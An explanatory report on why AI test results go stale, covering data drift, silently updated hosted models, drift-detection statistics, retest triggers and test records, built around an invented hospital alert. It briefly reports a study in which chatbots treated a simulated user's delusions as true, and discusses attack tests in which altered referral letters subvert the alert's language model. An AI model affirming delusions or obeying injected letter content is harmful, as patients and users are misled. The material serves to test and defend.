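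An older study suggests that ageing is common outside medicine too. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets on hospital delays, flights, share prices and weather. They trained each model on a year of data, tested it at random later dates and compared its error with its initial error. They found degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations, counting gradual rises in error, sudden rises and growing unpredictability. They had deliberately avoided datasets with abrupt changes.

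On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear regression stayed accurate on the same data. Knowing how much the data have changed is therefore not enough to predict how long a test result will stay valid. These were small forecasting models, so the 91% figure is not an estimate for today's general-purpose systems.

An outside event can make a test result out of date within weeks. A hospital that tested Kagerbauer and colleagues' surgical models at the end of March 2020 would have got an excellent result, but it would no longer have applied during the first wave of COVID-19 in April and May.

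### Hosted models that change under the same name

The language model in version 3.2 can change even faster, because its supplier can replace it overnight. Users of ordinary software components can see the version number and choose when to update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers of hosted language models can change the model, its safety policies or the servers behind it while customers keep using the same address.

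Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how OpenAI's models respond to a simulated user with delusions or conspiracy theories. They scored harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. In August 2025, the developers of an earlier benchmark had found roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in ChatGPT-5. When Kirgis and colleagues used the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name in early October, the ratio had roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two tests, so the reversal is less likely to have come from how the two teams worked.

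Fourteen conversations are a small sample, and the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" gave customers reason to expect updates. The change was also an improvement, so anyone still relying on the August result would have underestimated the model.

Using a model name that is supposed to refer to a fixed version is not a complete safeguard either. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach particular models) from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely first words or word fragments of its reply. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers counted only large shifts.

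They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at this rate, the chance that a model had not changed since its last test would be:

| Age of the test | Chance of no change |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 93% |
| 3 months | 81% |
| 6 months | 65% |
| 12 months | 42% |

The rate varied widely between suppliers. It was 2.2 changes a year at Fireworks, while the researchers detected none at OpenAI in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. Dividing 3 by 6.9 gives an upper bound of about 0.43 changes a year, so OpenAI's models could still be changing every two or three years. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company that hosts an open-weight model can alter how it runs, even though customers might expect these models to be the most stable.

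No provider confirmed a specific change. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether the answers got better or worse. The rate of 0.86 is therefore an estimate of how often a test result becomes doubtful, though results may become wrong much less often.

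Several studies that compare a model's answers have a different weakness in that they do not report the smallest change they could have detected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) lists these studies, including the one by Kirgis and colleagues and a well-known comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from March and June 2023. Without knowing the smallest detectable change, it is hard to interpret a finding of "no change", such as the one for ChatGPT-4o.

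Suppliers do not always notice when their systems change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models, which made some answers worse in August and early September 2025. One fault sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The company's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A customer who tested the model that week might have recorded an unusually bad result that was out of date within days.

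The software around a model can change too. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened Claude Code, its programming tool, but didn't affect customers who connected to the models directly. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one change was an added instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The provider of the hospital's alert also gives its language model instructions, and a small edit to them could change how the model reads referral letters.

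### Better attackers and the case of HAWK

The result of an attack test can go out of date even if the system, its data and its suppliers stay the same, because attackers improve. It is hard to say how quickly this happens, because testers seldom repeat the same test on an unchanged AI system with each year's best attackers.

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and submitted it as a candidate US standard. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this branch of cryptography, found a serious weakness in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the attack effectively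 halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest key, the expected work to break it fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

The design had not changed during those two years. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it on 28 July, so for several weeks the public record contained only the earlier, more favourable assessment.

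But the review had been less reassuring than a simple pass suggests. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, recalls three or four earlier attacks that "came very close". Another researcher thought only one modest step had been missing, and a human reached similar results later the same week. The designers withdrew HAWK from the standards process because a secure version would be too inefficient to compete. Near misses are therefore worth recording when testers attack an AI system, because a stronger attacker may be able to complete the attack.

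HAWK is a published mathematical design, so the time it took to break doesn't show how long a hospital alert will resist attack. But the hospital's testers face a similar problem with their threat model, which allows an attacker 40 hours and $5,000. As AI tools improve, an attacker will be able to do more with the same time and money. Even if the threat model stays the same, last year's attack success rate could now be too low.

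### Whether any general shelf life can be defended

A fixed expiry period for test results would suit systems that declined at a fairly predictable rate. Only the gradual effects of changing data come close to this, and even there Kopanitsa's four systems declined at different rates within one organisation. A hosted model or the methods available to attackers can change the day after a test. No expiry period can therefore guarantee that a result still holds, and any period short enough to be fairly safe for one system would mean needless retesting for another.

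The research is also too thin to show how long a test result stays valid, so a regulator that declared all results valid for 12 months would be making an administrative choice. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of clinical AI. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after release, but there was little agreement on methods or on what should prompt action, and little mature evidence from systems in routine care.

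Choosing 12 months can still be reasonable if the regulator treats it as the maximum age of a test result. Suppose that a change is equally likely on any day and that only a new test would reveal it. The change would go unnoticed for six months on average if the system is tested every 12 months, and for three months if it is tested every six. A maximum age limits how long people can rely on a wrong result, but it does not imply that the result is right until then.

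A year is too long to rely on a calibration result for an alert like System A, because the slope had clearly changed within six months. By September, the hospital should no longer assume from its March check that the alert's risk estimates are accurate, even if the alert still ranks patients well.

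## Monitoring between tests and deciding when to test again

By September, the hospital's last test of the alert is six months old, and the alert has run every hour since. Another full test would take weeks of work, so staff need an easier way to notice that something has changed. Few health systems seem to have planned for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

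### What staff can see at once and what has to wait

Staff can monitor operational signals without knowing what happened to any patient. These signals include the share of patients without a recent blood result, the age of the results, the spread of the risk estimates and the number of messages per 100 patients. A computer can calculate them every hour, so they can reveal a stopped laboratory feed the same night. But they don't show whether the alert is finding the patients who deteriorate.

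Measuring sensitivity and calibration requires knowing the outcomes. The time between a prediction and learning whether it was right is called the label delay. It is at least 24 hours for the alert and can be a year for a bank. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average default risk of 5% and has to wait 12 months to see whether about five of them default.

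When outcomes are rare, measuring sensitivity takes a long time even if the label delay is short. If the alert covers 400 new patients a week and 5% deteriorate, the hospital sees 20 deteriorations a week. It would need about 12 weeks to collect the 246 required for a ten-point confidence interval on sensitivity. A practical approach is to use operational signals as an early warning and outcomes to confirm it. Kore and colleagues recommend something similar for X-rays, where doctors have to supply the correct diagnoses. They suggest that a hospital can put off that expense until the input data have shifted.

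### The population stability index

The best-known measure of change in a model's inputs comes from credit scoring. To calculate the population stability index, staff sort an input into bins and compare the share of patients in each bin with the share at the time of the test:

PSI = Σ (*p*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) × ln(*p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ).

Here *q*ⱼ is the old share in bin *j* and *p*ⱼ is the new share. No term can be negative, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. Suppose the hospital tracks the age of each patient's latest blood result.

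| Age of latest result | March | October | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022 |
| 6 to 12 hours | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 12 hours | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means action is needed, so 0.063 would not prompt an investigation. But suppose the alert detects 98% of deteriorations when results are under 6 hours old, 90% when they are 6 to 12 hours old, and 50% when they are older. If deteriorations are equally common in all three groups, sensitivity has fallen from 86% to about 81%, only about one percentage point above the hospital's 80% pass mark.

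The customary levels also ignore the number of patients. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that these levels have no statistical justification and gives Yurdakul and Naranjo's correction. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by *nm*/(*n* + *m*) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples. With three bins, this product exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time.

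If the March sample had 4,000 patients and the October week has 400, the multiplier is about 364 and the result is 22.9, so the change is almost certainly real. On a single ward with 50 patients, the same index gives 3.1, which could easily be chance. An index of about 0.016 would be significant across the hospital, but on the ward it would have to reach about 0.12.

Small samples can make the index useless. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records in which nothing had changed, with ten bins and an alarm level of 0.2. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 it did so on about 12 days, and with 250 on fewer than one. The chi-squared rule gives an average index of about 0.18 from chance alone for one input with ten bins and 50 records. The index is also undefined when a bin is empty. Ba recommends a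 related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is still defined in that case.

With very large samples, even trivial changes become statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the overlap between the two distributions. In the hospital's example, adding the smaller share from each row gives an overlap of 90%, which a ward manager can understand without a statistician.

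The index cannot show why a change happened, whatever its value. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard that treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as risky. A new lender then checks the whole population for a marketing campaign, and everybody gains an enquiry without becoming any less likely to repay. The hospital would see a similar shift in its data if its laboratory changed the units of a blood test.

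### Two-sample tests and the problem of looking every week

A two-sample test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both samples came from the same population. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the cumulative shares. In March, 50% of patients had a result under 6 hours old, compared with 40% in October, so the gap is at least ten percentage points. At the 5% level, the gap has to exceed about

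1.36 × √((*n* + *m*)/*nm*),

which is 7 points for the whole hospital and 19 points for the ward of 50.

This test handles one input at a time, whereas maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many at once. MMD checks whether patients in each sample resemble one another more than they resemble patients in the other sample. It can detect a new combination of familiar values, such as more young patients with poor kidney function, but it needs a suitable measure of resemblance. With default settings, MMD almost never detected the age shifts that Singh introduced.

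Both tests assume the cases are independent. The alert produces 120 estimates for a patient who stays five days, and most will be nearly the same. If staff count these as 120 patients, the tests will raise alarms when nothing has changed. Staff should use one record per patient.

Tests also need enough data. When Kore and colleagues raised the proportion of men in their X-ray data, samples of 500 never came close to revealing the change. Samples of 4,000 revealed it once the increase reached 40%. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

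Repeated testing creates false alarms. If staff test one input every week at the 5% level, they will get about 2.6 false alarms a year (52 × 0.05), with a 93% chance of at least one. If they test 20 inputs, they can expect one false alarm a week and will soon stop reading the alarms.

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of inputs. Each of the 20 tests then uses a level of 0.25%, which returns the total to 2.6 false alarms a year. However, the hospital will miss more of the smaller shifts. Singh writes that the correction reduced both false alarms and sensitivity, but the study's detailed table shows the same false-alarm counts with and without it, so the study is poor evidence for the size of the trade-off.

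Ba uses a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. Staff rank the 20 *p*-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75% and so on. They flag every input up to the last one that falls below its limit. If the smallest *p*-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.6% and 3%, they flag three inputs, compared with one under Bonferroni.

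### Alarms that allow for repeated looks

Testing each week separately also wastes information, because three slightly bad weeks in a row may mean more than one very bad one. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total across weeks. Suppose 20% of patients normally have an old blood result, and the hospital tolerates up to 22%. Weeks of 25, 26 and 27% then add 3, 4 and 5 points, and the total of 12 crosses an alarm limit of 10. A week below 22% lowers the total, which cannot go below zero.

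The choice of limit affects both the number of false alarms and the speed of detection. *KAISEN* (2026) used a CUSUM to track a fairness gap between patients with different kinds of insurance, and introduced 48 artificial shifts. At one setting, the chart caught 40 of them, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. At a stricter setting, false alarms in one group of patients fell to zero, but detection took longer, and a degraded model would have kept scoring patients in the meantime. The paper recommends no default, and advises each user to set an acceptable false-alarm rate beforehand, using data from its own population.

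A sequential test can guarantee such a rate however often staff check the results. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), by Podkopaev and Ramdas, describes a test that tracks a model's errors instead of its inputs. The test calculates an upper bound on the original error rate and a lower bound on the average error rate since release. The lower bound is designed to hold at every date at once. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance the user chooses. The hospital could check daily for years and still keep the total probability of a false alarm below 5%.

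The guarantee delays the alarm. In March, the alert missed 14% of deteriorations, and the upper end of the interval was about 19.5%. With a tolerance of three points, the lower bound would have to pass 22.5% before the alarm is raised. A larger March test would have narrowed the interval and allowed an earlier alarm.

Averaging the miss rate since release can delay the alarm much more. Suppose the alert misses 14% of deteriorations for a year and then suddenly misses 30%. The average since release would take nearly 14 more months to reach 22.5%, even if the hospital knew every rate exactly. Staff could restart the average after each test, but every restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

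The method also needs outcomes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number that must be confirmed by combining a few confirmed outcomes with many predicted ones. Suppose another model predicts the outcomes of 1,000 patients, and the alert is wrong for 10% of them according to those predictions. Staff then check the outcomes of 100 other patients. The predictions imply an error rate of 9% in this group, but the true rate is 14%. Adding the five-point difference to the original 10% gives a corrected estimate of 15%.

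Poor guesses don't invalidate the guarantee, though they can make the method slower. But the patients staff check have to be a random sample. If doctors review only the cases that look odd to them, the correction will be wrong.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

Several methods try to do without outcomes. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors. They raise an alarm when the share of new cases it marks as likely errors rises too far. The second model doesn't have to be precise. In their experiments it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but still picked out between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the second model will not wrongly mark a larger share of cases than it did on the original data, which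 nobody can check without outcomes.

Another approach estimates performance from the model's own confidence. If the risk estimates add up to 40 for the patients the alert flagged and 10 for the others, about 50 deteriorations would be expected, 40 of them among flagged patients, so the alert's estimated sensitivity is 80%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) improves such estimates by first adjusting the confidence separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident about common outcomes and underconfident about rare ones. Across 6,572 test settings, the paper's tool reduced the error of the estimates by 43% in real-world classification tasks, compared with earlier methods.

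This calculation works only if the estimates remain calibrated on the new data, and in the clinical systems Kopanitsa examined, calibration usually failed first. Suppose the alert's estimates have become too extreme, so that 32 flagged patients deteriorate instead of the estimated 40, and 16 unflagged patients deteriorate instead of the estimated 10. The true sensitivity is 67%, but the calculation still gives 80%. Li and colleagues mainly considered changes in how data are acquired, such as a different scanner, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of a new treatment that alters patients' risks.

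*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pre-trained models for tabular data, explains why no method can avoid the problem. Whether accuracy falls depends on how many cases have moved into the region where the model makes mistakes, and finding that region requires outcomes. The study's detector compared data distributions and correctly raised no alarm in only 50% of trials with harmless shifts. Also requiring a drop in the model's confidence increased that figure to 83% and reduced detection of harmful shifts from 80% to 77%. That is a good trade, but on one bank marketing dataset a harmless shift sharply reduced the model's confidence, and the false alarms continued.

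| Method | Needs outcomes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | No | Suitable bins, enough patients, and an input that affects performance |
| Two-sample test | No | Independent cases and a correction for repeated tests |
| Sequential test of errors | Yes | Outcomes from a representative sample of current patients |
| Second model that predicts errors | No | No increase in the share of cases it wrongly marks |
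| Estimate from the model's confidence | No | Calibration that still holds |

The hospital should probably combine a few operational signals with a sequential test on outcomes. An estimate based on the alert's own confidence can give staff a reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence that the alert is working well.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest clinical test of drift detection among these studies in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*. They used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. Their model estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks from 91 inputs, such as laboratory tests and where the patient was admitted from.

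Comparing 91 inputs directly is difficult, so the researchers used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the outputs of a model trained on the original data. This method doesn't require patient outcomes. They looked at 14 days of patients at a time and moved the window forward daily.

The detector found shifts in comparisons of age groups, patients from nursing homes, and different types of hospital. It also detected a change in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It found no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive version of a heart test. The pandemic period as a whole did not differ detectably from earlier data, but the 14-day windows revealed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave.

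The detector could not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. The researchers identified the harmful ones later from the recorded deaths. For example, after the change in one of the blood tests, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

They also simulated a model that retrained itself when the detector raised an alarm. From March 2019 to August 2020, it did better than a model updated at fixed intervals and one that never changed. The paper reports that its AUROC during the pandemic was 0.44 higher than the unchanged model's. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, which is close to chance. The original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses, so the 0.44 is probably a misprint or in other units, and it would be unwise to rely on more than the direction of the result.

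The study was a simulation on old records. Doctors never saw the estimates, so the estimates could not prompt early treatment that would distort the outcomes, and nobody had to decide how to respond to an alarm. The researchers appear to have chosen the best update settings by trying many on the same 18 months of data, which a hospital starting in March 2019 could not have done. They also filled some gaps with later measurements, which a live system may not have when it needs them. The study is good evidence that a detector can find real shifts in hospital data, but it cannot show how many alarms staff would face or whether patients would benefit. Somebody would also have to test each retrained model, since it is a new version.

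### Fixed intervals, triggers or both

A retest trigger is an event or measurement, chosen in advance, that requires a new test. Possible triggers include an alarm, a new version, a new site, a supplier's change, an incident and a newly published attack. The alternative is to test at fixed intervals. Owotogbe and colleagues want both planned reassessments and new ones after important changes, including attacks discovered since the last assessment.

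In an invented example, a full test takes the hospital 40 person-days and a partial one takes 8. Four triggers occur in a typical year, each prompting a partial test, and together they catch two-thirds of harmful changes within days.

| Policy | Person-days a year | How long a harmful change goes unnoticed | What an inspector has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test every 6 months | 80 | 3 months on average | The dates of the reports |
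| Triggers only | 32 | Days for two-thirds of changes, no limit for the rest | A complete log of changes, incidents and alarms |
| Full test every 12 months, plus triggers | 72 | About 2 months on average | Both |

The combined policy is cheaper than testing every six months and finds changes sooner, but the six-month schedule would be better if the triggers caught fewer than half of the harmful changes. The hospital can't know in advance what share the triggers will catch, but it can count the problems each full test finds that the triggers missed, and shorten the interval between full tests if there are many.

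Triggers are also easier to evade than fixed test dates. A provider can avoid a triggered test by calling a new version a minor update, whereas an inspector can see from a calendar that a scheduled test is late. The definitions of triggers therefore have to leave little room for judgement, and any change to the model, its threshold, its instructions or its suppliers should count as one. Someone also has to be responsible for noticing triggers, because some, such as the publication of a new attack, will not show up in measurements on the wards.

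*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes investigating when the population stability index exceeds 0.1 and retraining when it exceeds 0.2. It would require a review if AUROC falls by more than 5%, the calibration slope changes by more than 20%, or the Brier score (the average squared gap between estimates and outcomes) rises by more than 15%. It also recommends retraining every 6 to 12 months.

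Fixed limits are easy to check, and the mix of measures is sensible. Kopanitsa's System A would have stayed just within the AUROC limit but eventually broken the calibration slope limit. But the limits for the index have the weakness Ba describes, and retraining is a poor response if the cause is a change of units. Al-Horani and Tadesse tell institutions to adjust the limits to their own patients and risk tolerance.

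Each trigger should also come with a deadline for the new test and a rule for using the system until then. After a drift alarm, the hospital might allow two weeks for the test and keep the alert running with extra checks by nurses. If someone publishes an attack on its language model, the hospital might stop sending letters to the model the same day.

### What to repeat

Testing everything after each small change would be so expensive that people would stop reporting changes. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend identifying which earlier conclusions a change may have affected. For the hospital's alert, the list might look like this:

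| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the risk model | The full test |
| New threshold only | Sensitivity and false alarms, recalculated from stored estimates, and any attack test that depends on the threshold |
| New language model or new instructions for it | Reading of ordinary and reworded letters, attacks through letters, slow replies, and one run of the whole system |
| New ward or hospital | Performance on its own patients, missing and late data, and a takeover drill with its staff |
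| Incident | The failure itself and close variants; the full test if nobody can find the cause |
| Newly published attack | Adaptive attacks on the exposed part |
| Drift alarm | The data feed first, then recent performance by group; the missing-data test if the pattern of gaps has changed |
| Maximum age reached | The full test |

Checking the data feed first after a drift alarm can save a lot of work, because a broken cable or changed unit is a fairly common cause and quick to find. If the feed is sound, the testers check outcomes next. Owotogbe and colleagues also advise checking automated alerts before treating them as evidence that a system has become less robust.

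A partial test is reasonable only when someone can explain in writing why the change doesn't affect the other results. "The threshold has no effect on how the language model reads letters" is a good explanation. If nobody can give one, the hospital needs to run the full test.

Several small updates, say five, might each pass a partial test and still interact in a way that none of those tests covered. A partial test should therefore not postpone the next full test.

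### Whether continuous monitoring makes dated tests unnecessary

For conditions that occur often, monitoring can largely replace dated tests. If a tenth of laboratory values go missing every week, a year of outcomes from those weeks is better evidence than a simulation of them. Some people would go further and drop dated tests altogether. They might argue that a test from March describes a few weeks of preparation on a copy of the system, while monitoring covers every patient on the real one, up to this morning.

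The argument fails for conditions that are rare or have not yet occurred. If the laboratory feed stops completely once every three years on average, a year of monitoring has only about a 28% chance of including at least one such failure. A hospital that waits for one will learn how the alert behaves only when patients are already exposed to the failure. Waymo likewise could not have foreseen its December 2025 failure from records of how its cars coped with smaller power cuts.

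Attacks are even harder to monitor. A year without a detected attack may mean that the defence works, that nobody tried, or that an attacker succeeded and hid the attack. Testers can tell a strong defence from an untested one only by attacking the system themselves, because they then know what they did and when.

Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. If the dashboard that counts old blood results takes its data from the same feed as the alert, both may stop updating together, and the screen will keep showing last night's healthy figures. The hospital should therefore test the monitoring too. Testers can remove whole blood samples from a copy of the data, replace the language model without telling the people on duty, and record which alarms sound and how long they take.

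## Recording the last test and judging whether it still counts

By December, the hospital has test reports, monitoring logs and a list of retest triggers. The chief executive wants to know when anyone last tested the alert under adverse conditions and what happened, but these documents don't help if nobody can find the answer in them. That answer belongs in a test record, which is a dated and signed account of what the testers did, which version they tested and what the result was.

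### Why the date and result should be at hand

People tend to ask about past tests when something is going wrong. If the laboratory feed fails at 2 a.m., the doctor in charge needs to know immediately whether the ward has ever practised for this. A slow answer is also a bad sign, because staff may be piecing together the details of an old test from emails or running one for the first time.

Anyone who knows the test date and version can compare the tested system with the one now running. Asking for a date also exposes tests that never happened. Inventing a date is riskier than making a hard-to-disprove claim such as "We test regularly", because server logs may show that the date is false.

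US federal agencies listed 445 high-impact uses of AI, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs, according to GovExec (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial site built on the agencies' lists, shows 45 of the 445 with pre-deployment testing established and 82 with it in progress. For the other 318, the agencies stated nothing. They had to answer the question only for systems already in use. Some of the 318 may not be in use, and a reader can't tell which, so the figure can't be taken as a count of untested systems making decisions about people.

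A record also names the person responsible for running the next test. The Federal Reserve's guidance to banks recommends naming the people responsible for each key activity, from a model's development to its monitoring. When the record lists a name with the due date, one person is accountable if the test is missed.

Outsiders also need the record. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a think tank, found it hard to learn from the Justice Department's AI inventory "who's conducting the oversight or auditing or stress testing", according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Independent checks can matter a good deal. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 published test results for AI models and found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Of 181 cases where several organisations reported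 the same measure, 94 differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Different test settings may explain many of these gaps, but confirming this requires a full record of both tests.

### How many organisations keep such records

There seem to be no good data on how many organisations could give the date and result of their last adverse-condition test. The nearest surveys cover related questions. Deloitte (2025) found that three-quarters of the banks it surveyed had at least 75% of their models in a formal inventory, but an inventory can include models that haven't been tested recently. *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 59% of the 681 professionals surveyed by ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, could not say how long their organisation would take to shut down an AI system if its security failed. Some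 of those organisations may have timed a shutdown without telling the respondent, but a result that the security staff don't know about is of little use in an emergency.

A practitioner writing for IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, says that a compliance team given a week "usually" could not produce a record of how its organisation uses each high-risk system. This is one person's experience, and it concerns records of use in general, which are easier to keep than records of tests.

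The best measurements come from Reuel and colleagues, but few of the results they studied concern a high-risk system in daily use. They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature setting. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these details on average and the developers none. The results come from public leaderboards, papers and similar sources, so developers may have fuller records in private. These findings give some reason to expect that good records are uncommon for high-risk systems, but no basis for estimating a percentage.

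### What a test record contains

Suppose the alert has a simpler history than before, in which the filter on referral letters worked and version 3.2 passed its attack test on 3 March 2026. The record might look like this:

| Field | The hospital's entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Test number | 2026-07, issued on 9 February, before the test began | A gap in the numbers reveals a test that somebody left out |
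| Dates of the run | 23 February to 3 March 2026 | The age of the result counts from the last day |
| Dates of the data | Patients admitted from November 2025 to January 2026, with the old blood analyser | A new test can use old patients |
| Version and configuration | Alert 3.2, its threshold and filter, the language model's release and instructions, and the test software | A change in any of these can change the result |
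| Parts tested | A copy of the whole alert, from the letter to the nurse's message | Problems elsewhere would not have shown up |
| Conditions | Two testers who knew how the filter worked spent 40 hours altering letters | A weaker attacker produces a better result |
| Pass mark | The best attack succeeds on at most 5% of new letters; agreed on 9 February | Nobody can move it later without leaving a trace |
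| All results | 8 of 400 letters succeeded (2%, with a 95% interval of 1.0% to 3.9%); a run on 27 February stopped when the server crashed | "Pass" alone hides the margin and the number of tries |
| Testers | Names, employer, access, and who paid them | Readers can judge their skill and independence |
| Signature | Head of clinical safety, 20 April 2026 | One person answers for the record |
| Fixes and retests | The company will block the 8 letters in its next version; no retest yet | A promised fix may not work |
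| Next test | After any new version or change of laboratory equipment, and by 3 March 2027 at the latest; head of clinical safety responsible | Anyone can see when it is overdue |

Laboratories that test materials or calibrate scales routinely do much of this. NIST's *ISO/IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018) summarises the international standard's requirements for their reports, which treat the date of the work and the date of issue as separate items. PJLA's *Reporting Results* (2022), a guide from an accreditation body, tells laboratories to give the date of issue even when the two dates are the same.

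The standard also requires a statement that the results relate only to the items tested. In *Question on Reporting*, European Accreditation considers a laboratory that left this statement out because its report already gave the product's serial number. European Accreditation ruled that a serial number is not enough and that the customer cannot agree to waive the statement. The hospital's equivalent is a sentence saying that the results apply only to version 3.2 with the settings listed. Someone reading the report in December needs that sentence to judge whether the test still counts.

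The configuration has to cover the test as well as the alert. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and public database for AI test results. It gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a model with reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge benchmark, from testers who used different software to run the questions. The records for about 99% of the runs in the database don't identify the service the tester used to reach the model, although the same model can behave differently on different services.

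For the entry on testers, *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends reporting their expertise and background, and the access, time, computing power and money they had. It also recommends reporting whether anyone independent reviewed their methods. If testers are worried about privacy, their backgrounds can be summarised anonymously.

A signature means little if somebody can edit the record afterwards. The laboratory standard requires an amendment to identify what has changed and refer to the original report. Batzner and colleagues apply a similar rule to their database, where nobody can alter an accepted record and errors lead to a visible correction or retraction. The standard also requires calibration laboratories to report an instrument's results before and after a repair, where both are available. The hospital should likewise report the alert's test results before and after a fix, because a reader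 who sees only the later result can't tell that the alert ever failed.

Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to keep a prioritised list of unresolved concerns and follow-up tests. In the hospital's record, the 8 successful letters belong on that list even though the alert passed.

The organisation that uses a system should decide when its next test is due, rather than the testers. Similarly, a calibration certificate must not recommend an interval unless the customer has agreed to it or the law requires it, because the owner knows how roughly people will use the instrument and the laboratory only knows how it performed on the day. Testers can report what they found in March, but a hospital will know before they do that it is about to buy a new analyser.

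### "278 days ago"

The laboratory changed its blood analyser on 10 June. Version 3.3 went live on 1 September with a retrained risk model and a newer language model. On 6 December, the chief executive asks when anyone last tested the alert against attack. The hospital can truthfully reply that the alert passed such a test 278 days ago. Under a one-year limit like New York's, the next test would not be due for another 87 days.

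Yet the March test covered neither the present model nor the present data. Letters that had no effect on the old language model may affect the new one. The analyser matters too, even though the attack came through the letters. Suppose the threshold is 30% and an altered letter lowers a patient's estimate by ten percentage points. In March, a patient at 43% would have dropped to 33% and still set off the alert. If the new analyser's slightly different readings put the same patient at 38%, the same letter lowers the estimate to 28%, and no nurse receives a message.

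The chief executive could not have learned any of this from the age of the test. A test of version 3.2 on 31 August would have been out of date the next morning. If the company had changed only the colour of the nurses' screen since March, and the laboratory had kept its analyser, the March result would still be useful evidence, although attackers may have improved since then. The chief executive therefore needs to ask what has changed since the last test as well as when it took place.

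| Follow-up question | What the hospital's records show |
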